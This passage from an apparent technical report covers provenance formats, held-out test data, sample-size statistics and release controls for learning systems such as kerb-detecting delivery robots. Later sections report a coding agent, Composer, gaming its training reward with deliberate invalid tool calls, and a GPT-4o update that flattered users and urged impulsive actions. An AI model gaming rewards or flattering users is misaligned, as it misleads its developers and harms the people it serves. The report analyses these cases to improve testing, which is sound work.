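But PROV does not settle when one thing derives from another. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it. Making the painting involved that paint, but most people would not say the painting derives from it. Software also cannot assume that derivation carries across several steps. In January 2013, Luc Moreau, one of PROV's editors, told the working group that it had reached no consensus on this (Moreau, 2013). So if the log links the clip to labelling model 10, and model 10 to detector 4.4, a program that follows only PROV's rules cannot conclude that the detector derives from the clip. The company has to add that rule itself. It may prefer PROV's looser relation, influence, which the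 documentation for the Python library prov describes as the most general.

SPDX is a format for bills of materials, which list what a product contains. Version 3.0.1 (SPDX, 2024) covers AI models and datasets as well as software. Its *RelationshipType* includes the relations "trainedOn" and "testedOn", so a customer's software could find the lists of training and test data without knowing anything about the company. However, "testedOn" does not show whether developers received only a total or watched every failure, and SPDX has no specific relation for inspecting a clip or choosing between models. The company could record these under "other", but that relation has no direction, so it would not show which item influenced the other, a serious loss in a graph of influence.

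A valid SPDX file also need not list the training data. To conform to SPDX's *AI* profile, a supplier has to state only each AI package's declared licence and the licence that the file's author concluded applies. SPDX's *Dataset* profile adds a vocabulary for describing how a dataset was prepared, its characteristics and how to get access to it. The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 5962 includes both profiles. A buyer who wants to see training data should therefore ask for the "trainedOn" entries by name, not just for a conforming file.

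Croissant is a format for describing datasets so that machine-learning software can load them. The Open Data Institute counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions on the Hugging Face website alone. Version 1.1, set out in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), recommends the PROV vocabulary for provenance. A version 1.1 file can record the origin of anything from a whole dataset to a single value, so it could name the annotator behind every kerb label. It can also carry conditions of use, which MLCommons (2026) wants software to enforce automatically. The company could define "reserved for testing" as one of these conditions.

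Croissant labels such as "training" and "test" describe how the publisher intends the data to be used, but a developer may use it differently. Version numbers can also be ambiguous, because MLCommons recommends leaving the version unchanged when new files are added to a dataset that keeps growing. "Trained on fleet data 2.1" could therefore refer to different clips in June and July. A training log that lists each file's checksum, or digital fingerprint, avoids this ambiguity.

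| What the company wants to record | PROV | SPDX 3.0.1 | Croissant 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained on the clip | As an activity | Directly | With PROV's terms |
| Developers saw only a total score | As an activity, with a type the company defines | Only that a test took place | With PROV's terms |
| An engineer watched the clip | As an activity with a named agent | Only as "other" | With PROV's terms |
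| Who labelled one frame | Yes | No specific relation | Yes |
| Nobody may train on the clip | No, since it describes the past | Only through licence terms | Yes, as a condition of use |

PROV is the best base for the delivery company, which would have to add the four states itself. The company can also use Croissant to describe each dataset and SPDX to give customers a summary. All three formats work only if someone enters the information.

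### Looking for use that nobody recorded

When entries are missing, testers can check the training data or the model for signs that the field data was used. The error rates in the following examples are hypothetical, and testers would have to measure their own.

*Near-duplicate search* compares reserved pictures with training pictures. Checking 1,000 against a million takes a billion comparisons, so a program that wrongly matches one pair in a million will raise 1,000 false alarms, which is few enough for people to check. Missed matches are a bigger concern. Testers can estimate how many there are by planting known overlapping pairs, such as 200 kerbs that two robots filmed from different angles. If the program finds 120 of these pairs, it misses 40%. If the real search then finds 30 genuine matches, testers can estimate a total of about 50 overlaps, provided that the planted pairs were about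 as hard to match as the real ones. Testers also need the training data, which a vendor may refuse to provide.

*Marker strings* are random sequences of characters that testers put into test files. A developer can search for the string and remove the files before training. If the files stay in the training data, testers can check whether the model assigns the string a higher probability than 999 other strings made in the same way but never released. A model that was never trained on the string would rank it first only once in 1,000 times. It is much harder to control how often the check misses a file that was used, since a model may be trained on a string several times without memorising it, and a developer may remove the string but keep the rest of the file. Marker strings suit software agents, whose logs are text. A string in a video file's description is lost when someone extracts the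 frames. Even a strong match does not prove that the model was trained on the test itself, because the string might also have appeared on a web page that discussed the test.

In *membership inference*, testers look for records on which a model does unusually well, which may mean it trained on them. They compare the model's confidence on the reserved clips with its confidence on clips it cannot have trained on. Suppose the method flags 20% of the clips a model trained on and 1% of other clips. If the developers trained on 20 of 1,000 reserved clips, the method would flag about four of those 20 and about ten of the other 980. Most of the flags would be wrong, and the method would miss about 16 clips used in training, so it is a poor way to determine whether the model trained on a particular clip.

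It works better for a whole set. If it flags 60 of the 1,000 clips instead of the ten expected by chance, the share that the model trained on is

(0.06 − 0.01) / (0.20 − 0.01) ≈ 26%

This holds only if the comparison clips resemble the reserved ones. If the comparison clips come from winter and the reserved ones from summer, the model may be more confident on the reserved clips simply because summer clips are easier. If a model was trained on each record only once, among a great many others, the difference may also be too small to detect.

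None of these checks can show that an engineer watched a clip and changed a speed limit. For that, the company needs a log of who opened each file, and storage that prevents anyone from opening a file without being logged.

### Pretrained models with unknown training data

Few companies train a vision model from scratch. The delivery company might download a model that an outside laboratory trained on a huge collection of pictures, then adapt it to kerbs. In the graph, the downloaded model is a point with no arrows leading into it.

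It is safest to assume that the laboratory trained the model on everything that was public before the model's release. The company should therefore not use public collections of street scenes as independent tests. Its own clips count as unused in training if they never left its servers, or if the robots recorded them after the laboratory froze the model. An update to the model changes that date, so the log should record the exact version.

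The model may still have trained on other people's photographs of the same kerbs. Whether this is leakage depends on where the robots will work. If the laboratory's pictures cover most city streets, they probably cover the next district too, and the detector will benefit there as it did in the test. If they cover the company's present towns much better than the one it plans to enter, the test score will overstate how well the detector will perform in the new town.

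If a model runs on a vendor's computers, the testers have to send their clips to the vendor. Unless the contract forbids the vendor to keep the clips, the testers should count every one as exposed to the vendor's next model. They may also be unable to test the model separately from the product around it. In that case, the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends testing the whole system for the usual weaknesses of machine learning, such as oversensitivity to small changes in the input and poor worst-case performance. The delivery company could do that with new recordings and staged kerbs.

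### Reserving data before anyone looks

The company has already split its existing records by place and time, but it also needs a rule for the records that arrive every night. The upload software could group new clips by event, draw a random number for each group and reserve one group in five before anyone watches the clips. Later clips of the same event would join its group. If staff watched the clips first, developers would ask for the most instructive failures, leaving the reserved set with the clips they did not want. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives 10 to 30% as a common share to set aside for testing. It also recommends that testers help divide the data, which would let them check that no one has redrawn the random numbers.

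A neutral custodian should hold the reserved clips, run finished versions of the system on them, return only the agreed result and log every access. The custodian should not report to the head of development or earn a bonus for an early release. For a small company, an outside test laboratory might be the only custodian that meets both conditions.

The trusted agent in the Department of Defense manual, who helps testers "withhold and reserve" their datasets, has much the same duties. The program manager, who is also responsible for delivering the system, sets up the role with the testing organisations. The manual's glossary doesn't define the role, and the manual doesn't bar the agent from working for the developer. Testers should therefore get the agent's independence written into the test plan. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems says testers should insist on deciding for themselves whether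 data are fit for independent testing, which would give them a stronger position.

The manual also expects the independent test set to grow so that it covers more of the conditions of use "with statistical significance". The requirements and test plans should define this growth in advance, which makes it harder for a company to add easy cases after a bad result. Additions still make scores hard to compare. Suppose detector 4.3 found 95% of the kerbs in the old set, and detector 4.4 finds 93% after the testers add a winter's recordings. If the testers also run 4.3 on the enlarged set and it finds only 91%, they can tell that 4.4 is better on that set and that its score is lower than 95% because the added recordings are harder.

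The manual has no matching rule for retiring items that developers have seen. Removing each clip when a developer sees it makes the test easier, because developers mostly ask for clips on which the detector failed. The measured failure rate then falls although the detector hasn't changed, as it does with deletion requests.

The custodian could instead retire clips by age. If the set holds four quarterly batches, the custodian releases the oldest to the developers every three months, regardless of its results, and adds a new one. Developers then get every clip within about a year. If the set is meant to test unfamiliar streets, the custodian has to replace clips by district, because releasing an old clip of a street would make that street familiar to the next detector. If an urgent failure forces the custodian to release a clip early, the report should keep the old result for versions frozen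 before the release and exclude that event group from later scores.

### How many independent cases a claim needs

Suppose the company wants to claim that its robots fail on fewer than one delivery in 1,000. The testers choose deliveries at random, and the robots complete all of them without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening in *n* independent deliveries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which gives

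*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 3,000 deliveries, the limit is 0.0998%, just under one in 1,000. The fleet makes that many deliveries in half a day, but checking each one for failures would take much longer.

A good system can easily fall short of this standard. If the robots actually fail once in 3,000 deliveries, a third of the claimed rate, they have only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about one in 630. The testers should therefore plan for more cases and fix the number in advance, so that nobody stops the test when the results happen to look good.

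The calculation also requires independent cases. Suppose the 3,000 cases are clips from 150 drives, 20 from each, and that results from the same drive have a correlation of 0.3, because they share the same rain, lens and streets. The effective number of cases is

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*) = 3,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 3,000 / 6.7 ≈ 450

where *N* is the number of clips, *m* the number per drive and *ρ* the correlation. With no failures, 450 cases support a limit of only about one in 150. Taking more clips from the same drives would barely help. Even an unlimited number from these 150 drives would count as no more than 500 cases (150 / 0.3). To match 3,000 independent cases, the testers would need about 20,100 clips from 1,005 drives, or one clip from each of 3,000 drives.

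This correction is approximate. A test without failures contains no information about the correlation *ρ*, so the testers have to estimate it from earlier versions that did fail. If they have no such data, they can count each drive as one case, which gives a limit of 2% for 150 drives.

The fleet doesn't meet rare conditions often enough for the company to make strong claims about them. For example, it meets about 22 kerbs with a hidden edge each year. A year without a failure at these kerbs would support a claim that the failure rate is below 13%, and a claim of one in 1,000 would need 136 such years. The company can make a strong claim about ordinary deliveries, but for hidden edges it has to supplement field data with staged kerbs, extra sensors or lower speeds.

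### When there is only one severe event

A robot rolls off a kerb on a wet night, and a cyclist who swerves around it suffers a serious head injury. The company has only one recording of the accident, which its developers want to use for training and its testers want to reserve for independent tests.

The developers can argue that the recording may show the cause, and that another person could be hurt while it stays locked in an archive. A single recording is also nearly useless as an independent test. A version that still failed in half of such situations would have an even chance of passing, and one pass shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than 95%. After the developers have used the recording, it can still serve as a regression test.

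The testers can reply that a model trained on millions of clips may learn very little from this one except how to recognise that street. It would then pass the replay, managers would believe the fault was gone, and the robots would return to wet streets too early. If engineers first wrote a fix using a verbal description and similar recordings, the untouched clip could expose a bad fix, though passing a single case is much less informative than failing it.

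The decision depends on whether the engineers can find the cause without the recording, and on how much harm a delay could do. If the company keeps its robots off wet streets in the meantime, the engineers could spend a few days developing a fix from the description alone. The custodian could then test the fix on the recording once before giving them access to it. If the robots have to keep working on wet streets, the engineers should get the recording immediately.

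In either case the developers end up with the clip, so the company should test on later occurrences. The evaluation in the National Academies chapter needs records of the new conditions that engineers did not use for retraining. Engineers lack such records at first, and later occurrences supply them. The company should define in advance what counts as an occurrence, for instance any kerb whose edge is under water after dark, and send each new recording to the custodian first. It also has to record the kerbs that the robots handle well. The present capture rule saves a clip only after an unplanned stop, so a perfect detector would leave no evidence of its successes. The robots could save a clip of every wet crossing at kerbs known to flood.

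Suppose the old version failed at 40% of hidden edges, and the new one handles the next 11 without a failure. If nothing had improved, the chance of 11 successes in a row would be 0.6^11, or about one in 280. This is strong evidence of an improvement, but the failure rate could still be as high as 24%. The custodian should keep these 11 recordings closed to developers unless one reveals a new danger. If developers trained on each recording as it arrived, every new version would start with no test cases, and a company that releases a version each month would collect only about two recordings per version.

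Detecting an improvement by counting injuries would take far longer. If an accident causing injury happens about once a year, a fleet that hasn't improved still has a 37% chance of going a year without one. At the same level of exposure, its chance of going three years without one is 5%.

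## Should new field data change a deployed system automatically?

Once engineers have trained a detector on the recording of the cyclist's accident, the company could send the new version to all 200 robots that night. It could also let the robots retrain themselves on the street, without waiting for engineers. Either choice would fix a known fault sooner but could introduce a new one that nobody has tested for.

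### Four activities that people call learning

| Activity | Wet-kerb example | What changes on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | A robot uploads the clip. | Nothing |
| Retraining offline | Engineers train detector 4.4 on the company's own computers. | Nothing |
| Releasing a new version | A manager sends detector 4.4 to the robots. | All 200 robots change together, to a version that testers have run. |
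| Learning during operation | A robot adjusts its own detector after the fall. | One robot changes at once, to a version that nobody has run before. |

The company can collect data and retrain every night without affecting anyone on the pavement. The risk starts when the robots' behaviour changes. If a company retrains offline and releases the result automatically every few hours, its fleet behaves almost as if it were learning on the street, but each version is still a file that someone could test.

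The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems calls learning during operation "dynamic learning" and describes it as not yet widespread. Not every change a robot makes for itself is dynamic learning. For example, if a robot marks a new trench on its map and warns the other robots, their software handles it like any other trench, and testers have already checked that behavior.

### The argument for a release decision

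The case for a separate decision before a deployed system changes has four premises:

1. Test evidence applies to the configuration that testers ran.
2. Learning changes the configuration.
3. Field data can be wrong, unrepresentative or planted, so the change may be for the worse.
4. Learning from common cases can damage performance on rare ones, and everyday use may not reveal the damage.
5. Therefore, someone should obtain new test evidence and decide on it before a changed system operates in the field.

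Some Pentagon testing officials doubt the first premise. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from its developmental testing office, describes AI-enabled systems as continuously evolving, which makes fixed test configurations "a thing of the past". It recommends continuing to test them after deployment. On this view, testers might do better to evaluate the learning procedure than any one version. Suppose the company reruns 59 past updates and finds that none made the robots worse. It could then claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such updates do harm. But the claim holds only if the next update resembles the last 59, and it may not when the streets have changed, which is when the company most needs an update. A system that keeps changing also has a definite configuration at any moment, which engineers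 can copy and test. Continuous change makes test results go out of date sooner, which is a reason to test more often.

An update can spread a bad habit to 200 robots overnight, whereas a human courier's bad habit stays with one courier. The fact that nobody re-examines a courier who has learned a new street is therefore a poor reason to reject the second premise. Most updates alter a model only slightly, but a small change can still matter a great deal. In the guidebook's example of the vehicle that learns to avoid brown ground, the adaptation "may be barely perceptible", yet a vehicle that refuses to cross a ploughed field may be useless on a farm. Some evidence carries over after an update. A new battery monitor probably leaves the kerb results valid, but an engineer has to check that the monitor doesn't interact with how the robot handles kerbs.

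A resident who is tired of the robots could plant misleading data by laying shiny tape across the pavement until the robots learn to avoid the street. An enemy could do much the same with decoys. Defenders of live training reply that artificial data have errors too. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, points out that a programmer's computer can be simulated very accurately, but the programmer much less so. Training on real use removes that source of error. This is a good argument for using field data, but it doesn't solve the problem of planted data. Before releasing an update, the company could test the robots on ordinary wet streets, which would show whether they had begun to refuse shiny ground.

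A numerical example illustrates the fourth premise. Suppose 1% of kerbs are under water, and an update raises the detector's success rate on the other kerbs from 98% to 98.5% but lowers it on submerged ones from 90% to 60%. The overall score rises from 97.9% to 98.1%, although the detector now misses four times as many submerged kerbs. In the extreme case, which the guidebook lists as "catastrophic forgetting", new learning eventually replaces nearly all of the initial training. Engineers can reduce the danger by mixing old examples into the training data and automatically rerunning known cases before every update. These measures protect only the rare cases that engineers have thought of and recorded.

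The premises strongly support requiring new evidence before a system's behaviour changes. They do not settle whether a person must weigh that evidence each time or could approve a range of changes in advance.

### The case for faster change

People who want faster change point to the harm done by waiting. In September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on weapons that stop drones. *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, from the trade site ExecutiveGov, reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Where tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials must grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version in November.

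The other argument is that opponents adapt. Suppose an enemy repaints its vehicles every two weeks and a new detector takes four weeks to approve. Each detector will then be two repaints out of date when it is approved. The guidebook acknowledges that a trustworthy system that learns could have significant advantages in combat over one that responds predictably. Its list of risks therefore includes outdated or overly burdensome tests, and an enemy exploiting a system that could have learned but didn't. It also includes systems that drift away from the performance their users need.

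In an October 2026 letter about a new Pentagon programme to adopt autonomous weapons, Owen West and Max Strasiser describe their goal as "a system built to adapt at scale". The letter, which MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* summarises, is mainly about buying and replacing equipment faster. Commanders could adapt this way without any drone retraining itself.

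According to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, Hegseth's memorandum bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The services save time by reusing the old evidence, which they could not do for a weapon that had changed itself since the review.

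The delivery company can put rough figures on its own choice. Testing for *D* days costs *D* × *b* harmful stops, where *b* is the number per day that the fix would prevent. (A harmful stop is one that puts somebody at risk, such as a stop in a cycle lane.) Skipping the tests costs about

*q* × *h* × *T*

where *q* is the chance that the update makes the robots worse, *h* the extra harmful stops per day if it does, and *T* the number of days before the company notices and reverses it.

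At a 40% failure rate, the robots fall off about nine hidden edges a year. Even if the fix would prevent all nine, delaying it for two weeks of testing would lead to about a third of a fall on average. Suppose the fleet normally has six harmful stops a day, one update in 20 doubles that, and the company needs two days to react. Skipping the tests then adds an average of 0.6 harmful stops per update, so waiting is better if the tests would catch the bad updates. If the fault being fixed caused one harmful stop every day, the same delay would lead to 14, and the company should act immediately. It may be able to do so without a new model by keeping the robots off wet streets. A military unit often has no such option, because withdrawing a drone may also endanger people.

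### A coding agent that changes every five hours

Some software agents already change faster than any robot fleet could safely do. Cursor, which makes programming tools, trains its coding agent, Composer, on the way people use it. Daily Dose of Data Science dates Cursor's account of the method to March 2026. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, each cycle has these steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, from people's sessions with the current version.
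2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. A training run adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its evaluation sets to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. This is offline retraining with very frequent releases, and Cursor tests every version before releasing it. The speed also helps training, because the data come from the model Cursor is adjusting, or nearly the same one. With older data, training could more easily push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

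Cursor compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. For Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewards, so they are better evidence of users' satisfaction than of correct code.

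The reward caused two failures. In one case, Composer had to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call. This left a gap in the data, as a faulty capture rule does, and Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because those failures never counted. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

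In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, with no penalty for code it did not write. Training began to favour clarifying questions over risky edits. This would have sharply reduced editing, but Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, which makes each attempt something like a bug report. This is plausible when users can see the fault quickly, and Composer's users currently respond within about an hour. But a security hole may stay hidden for months, and a pedestrian who jumps out of a robot's way sends no feedback. A programmer can also reject a bad edit before running it, while a cyclist sharing a lane with a robot cannot reject its bad moves in advance.

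### User feedback and GPT-4o

Testing and human approval did not stop OpenAI from releasing a faulty update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the updated model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

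The ratings were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward, which had held flattery in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see the problem, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

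The trial had the same weakness as a test set labelled by a model that makes the same mistakes as the detector. Users' approval had shaped the new version and was then the main evidence for releasing it. The delivery company would make this mistake if it trained its robots to reduce operator takeovers and then judged them by that same measure, because robots that waited at every kerb until the street was empty would score very well.

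OpenAI now promises to block releases over behavioural concerns even when the figures from user trials look good. The episode is evidence that a release decision can fail when the people making it rely on the wrong measure. But the update was a distinct version, so OpenAI could go back to the previous one. If each user's copy had been learning separately, there would have been no single version to restore.

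### When a system shapes its own future data

A deployed system affects the records that its developers will use next, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose kerb crossings make up 10% of the training clips, and the robots learn routes with fewer kerbs. If each monthly update halves the number of crossings recorded and the number of other clips stays the same, crossings make up only about 0.3% of the clips after five months. The detector may then get worse at detecting kerbs. If it does, the robots will fall more often at the few kerbs they still cross, and the next update will steer them away from those too.

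The loop can also preserve a mistake. If workers leave a hole at a corner and a robot falls in, the fleet may learn to avoid that corner. Even if the workers filled the hole the next day, the fleet would keep avoiding the corner, because no robot would go back and record the change.

All this could look like progress if judged by the incident reports alone. Kerb falls might drop from 20 a month to one because the robots cross 95% fewer kerbs, which a count of crossings would reveal.

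The company can keep its old kerb clips in the training data, which slows the forgetting but adds no new information about the streets. To get new information, it could send a small random share of deliveries along the avoided routes with an operator watching. This would deliberately send robots where they may fall, so a staged test with the road closed would be better at a corner beside a busy road.

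People adapt to the robots as well. Once pedestrians know that a robot always stops for them, more of them will step in front of it, so recordings from the first year will show more careful people than those on the street today. Operators who trust a new version may take over later than they used to. A model trained on last year's takeovers would then wrongly rate the street as easier because the operators had become more confident.

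### From candidate to release

Detector 4.4 could reach the robots in five steps, with the riskier ones last.

1. *Regression tests.* Engineers rerun the known faults, including the wet-kerb clip. This may take only minutes, and a failure sends the version back.

2. *Independent test.* The custodian runs the frozen version on the reserved clips and compares the result with a pass mark that the company set beforehand.

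3. *Shadow running.* Detector 4.4 runs on the live camera pictures in all 200 robots while 4.3 continues to steer. Suppose the two disagree at 120 kerbs in a day. Staff check the clips and find that 4.4 was right at 100, 4.3 was right at 15, and five are unclear. Engineers then study the 15 for a common cause. Nobody is at extra risk, provided that the robot's computer can run both versions without slowing down, and the test covers this week's streets and weather. But if both versions miss a kerb, there is no disagreement to check, so staff should also look at a random sample of crossings. They also learn nothing about how people would react to a robot that 4.4 was steering.

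4. *Limited release.* Detector 4.4 steers ten robots in different districts. The company decides in advance which results would end the trial, so that a manager with a deadline cannot explain away the first accident.

5. *Wider release, with rollback ready.* Every robot keeps a working copy of 4.3, and staff practise going back to it. They have to restore the matching settings and map as well, because 4.3 may misread a map made for 4.4. A robot that has lost its connection can't receive the order, so it should stop by itself when it has been out of contact for too long. Rollback also brings the old fault back, which might mean keeping the robots off wet streets again.

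### How long ten robots need

Suppose the present version makes one harmful stop per 1,000 deliveries, and the company wants to know whether 4.4 has doubled that rate. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. By the normal approximation, the number of deliveries needed is

*n* = (1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

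where *p*₀ is 0.001, the old rate, and *p*₁ is 0.002, the doubled one. The figure 1.645 corresponds to the one-sided 5% test and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The result is about 8,030 deliveries. Ten robots make 300 a day, so they need about 27 days.

In that time the company would expect eight harmful stops at the old rate and 16 at the doubled rate. With such small numbers the approximation is a little optimistic, and an alarm at 13 stops would go off by chance about 6.5% of the time. The calculation also treats the old rate as known, which is reasonable because the company is still measuring it on the other 190 robots. But if the ten robots work on unusually easy streets, the comparison will be wrong no matter how long it runs.

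The company would detect a much worse version sooner. If version 4.4 had raised the rate of harmful stops tenfold, there would be an 80% chance of at least two on the first day. At the old rate the chance is only 4%, so the company could suspend the trial after two harmful stops in one day.

Trying the version on ten robots first limits the harm it can do while staff confirm whether a stop was harmful. If that takes three days, a doubled rate of harmful stops would cause about one extra harmful stop across ten robots, compared with 18 across the whole fleet of 200. The expected number of harmful stops in 8,030 deliveries is the same either way, but the whole fleet would make those deliveries in about 32 hours, and a trial that short might include no rain.

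None of this works if the version keeps changing. At Cursor's pace, the company would replace the detector about 130 times in 27 days, and the ten robots together would make only about 60 deliveries with each version. If every robot learned separately, the company would have 200 configurations making 30 deliveries a day each. Detecting a doubled rate in one of them would take about nine months, and that robot would have changed again by then.

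### What the rules require

| Rule | What it covers | What follows a change | Approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Tests to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded | Its testing requirements contain no such route. |
| US change control plans | Medical devices | A new submission for a significant change outside the plan | Yes, for changes in an authorised plan |
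| EU AI Act, Articles 15(4) and 43(4) | High-risk AI systems | A new conformity assessment for a substantial modification | Yes, for changes that the provider specified at the first assessment |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Software updates to road vehicles | A check on whether the update affects approved features | For the maker's update process |

The US Department of Defense's weapons directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a system's algorithms on new data. It also requires suitable testing of any change made after the first operational tests, and the Pentagon's operational test director can order extra tests for every new or revised operating state. A weapon that retrained itself mid-mission could hardly meet these requirements, although they do not mention learning during operation. The guidebook recommends the same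 principles for autonomous systems that are not weapons.

The directive may soon change. The 90-day update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the Pentagon must then review the directive every year. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks that a rapid update posed to US and allied troops if the new version compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. The revision was still under way after UN talks in early September, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* ("The US and Russia have weakened the rules on controlling autonomous weapons"), which cited the Washington Post.

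The directive also calls for monitoring, so that the military can tell when a change in the system or its surroundings requires more tests. The military may not always do this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample.

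Other defence rules do not fully cover systems that learn. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires testers to characterise how a system's behaviour emerges as it learns from its inputs, but excludes reinforcement learning. A software instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction is written for code, so it may not cover a training run that changes a model's weights but not the code. The guidebook also cites a 2023 political declaration, endorsed by 58 countries, under which states should ensure that self-learning military systems keep their critical safety features.

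Medical devices have the most developed system of advance approval for changes. When a manufacturer submits a device to the Food and Drug Administration, it can include a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it intends to make. In the plan, the manufacturer also explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For example, it could retrain a tumour detector on images from a new scanner, provided the detector still finds the required share of tumours. The agency's guidance allows for automatic changes, but they must follow the authorised plan.

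The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Article 43(4) exempts a change from a new assessment if the provider defined the change and its effect on performance in advance. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under other EU safety laws. Cars are mostly outside both articles because the Act leaves them to vehicle legislation.

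In countries that have adopted UN Regulation No. 156, a vehicle manufacturer needs a certified process for managing software updates. For each update, it must identify the affected vehicles and check whether the update affects anything the authorities approved. If so, it must contact them again. If a wireless update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. This safeguard doesn't cover a new model that installs correctly but drives worse, so the manufacturer still needs a rollback plan for that case.

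### Whether pre-approved limits are enough

With advance approval, a person still makes the release decision, but makes it earlier and for a range of changes instead of a single version. Whether this is safe depends on how well testers can cover that range.

Testers can check automatic changes in advance when only a single setting changes. Suppose the company lets software choose the robots' speed on wet ground, between 0.5 and 0.8 metres per second. Testers can try both ends of the range and several speeds between them. They need to include the lower speeds because going slower can be less safe. A robot that crosses an eight-metre road in ten seconds at the highest speed needs 16 at the lowest, and the lights may change before it gets across. If the whole range passes, testers have effectively covered any speed the software chooses within it, and the robot only has to log each change.

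A detector has millions of weights, and limiting how far each can change would do little to help the company predict which kerbs the detector will miss. The company could limit the robot's actions instead. In *runtime assurance*, one of the methods the guidebook recommends for dynamic learning, a simpler program monitors the learned one and takes over when the learned one approaches a limit. Such a program could prevent a robot from speeding up near a known kerb, but it could not protect the robot from a kerb that was missing from the map and undetected by the sensors.

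A third kind of limit is a pass mark, where software retrains the detector, tests it and releases any version that passes. If each version may score up to half a point below the previous one, ten updates could lower the score by five points without a failed test. The company should therefore compare each version with the last one that a manager approved.

How often the system is updated also matters. Suppose one update in ten is harmful and the test catches 95% of those. With monthly updates, a harmful version gets through about once in 17 years. With daily updates, about two get through every year. This assumes the test stays equally reliable, but in practice, hundreds of pass-or-fail results from one set of clips would gradually tune the detector to those clips.

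Automatic release is acceptable when testers have covered the permitted range, people would notice a bad change quickly, and the company could reverse it before it caused serious harm. Delivery-time estimates meet these conditions, and a preference between two familiar routes might too. The kerb detector does not meet them, because its worst failures are rare and the first one after a bad update could injure somebody.

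A military unit whose enemy keeps repainting its vehicles might reasonably accept a wider range of automatic updates, since waiting can also lead to deaths. The unit's commanders could approve these updates for a few weeks at a time and limit them to recognising types of vehicle that the drone is already allowed to attack. Adding a new type of target would still need a separate decision.
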